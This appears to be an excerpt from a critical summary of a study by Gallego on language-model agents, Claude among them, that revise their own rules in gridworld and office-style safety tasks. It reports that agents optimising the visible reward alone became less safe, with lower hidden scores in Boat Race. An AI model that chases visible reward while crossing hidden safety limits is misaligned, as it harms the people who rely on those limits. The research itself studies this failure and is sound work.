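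Gallego also tested agents that revised their rules using the visible reward alone, and some became less safe. In Boat Race, Claude's typical hidden score was −10 with this approach and 20 with warnings. Gallego concludes that agents need a separate safety signal to find hidden limits. The comparison is somewhat weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the reward-only agents received the message "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when they had done something dangerous. This false reassurance, rather than the missing signal, may have caused some of the harm.

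Gallego also rewrote the five safety problems as office and software tasks, such as moving a database or reviewing compliance, and both models stopped triggering warnings by the final round in all of them. This shows that the approach can handle a change of setting. But Gallego designed the new tasks to contain the same dangers as the grids, and used the same prompt and accurate warnings. Gallego did not test warnings that arrive late or fail to appear, and expects missing warnings to be more harmful than false ones.
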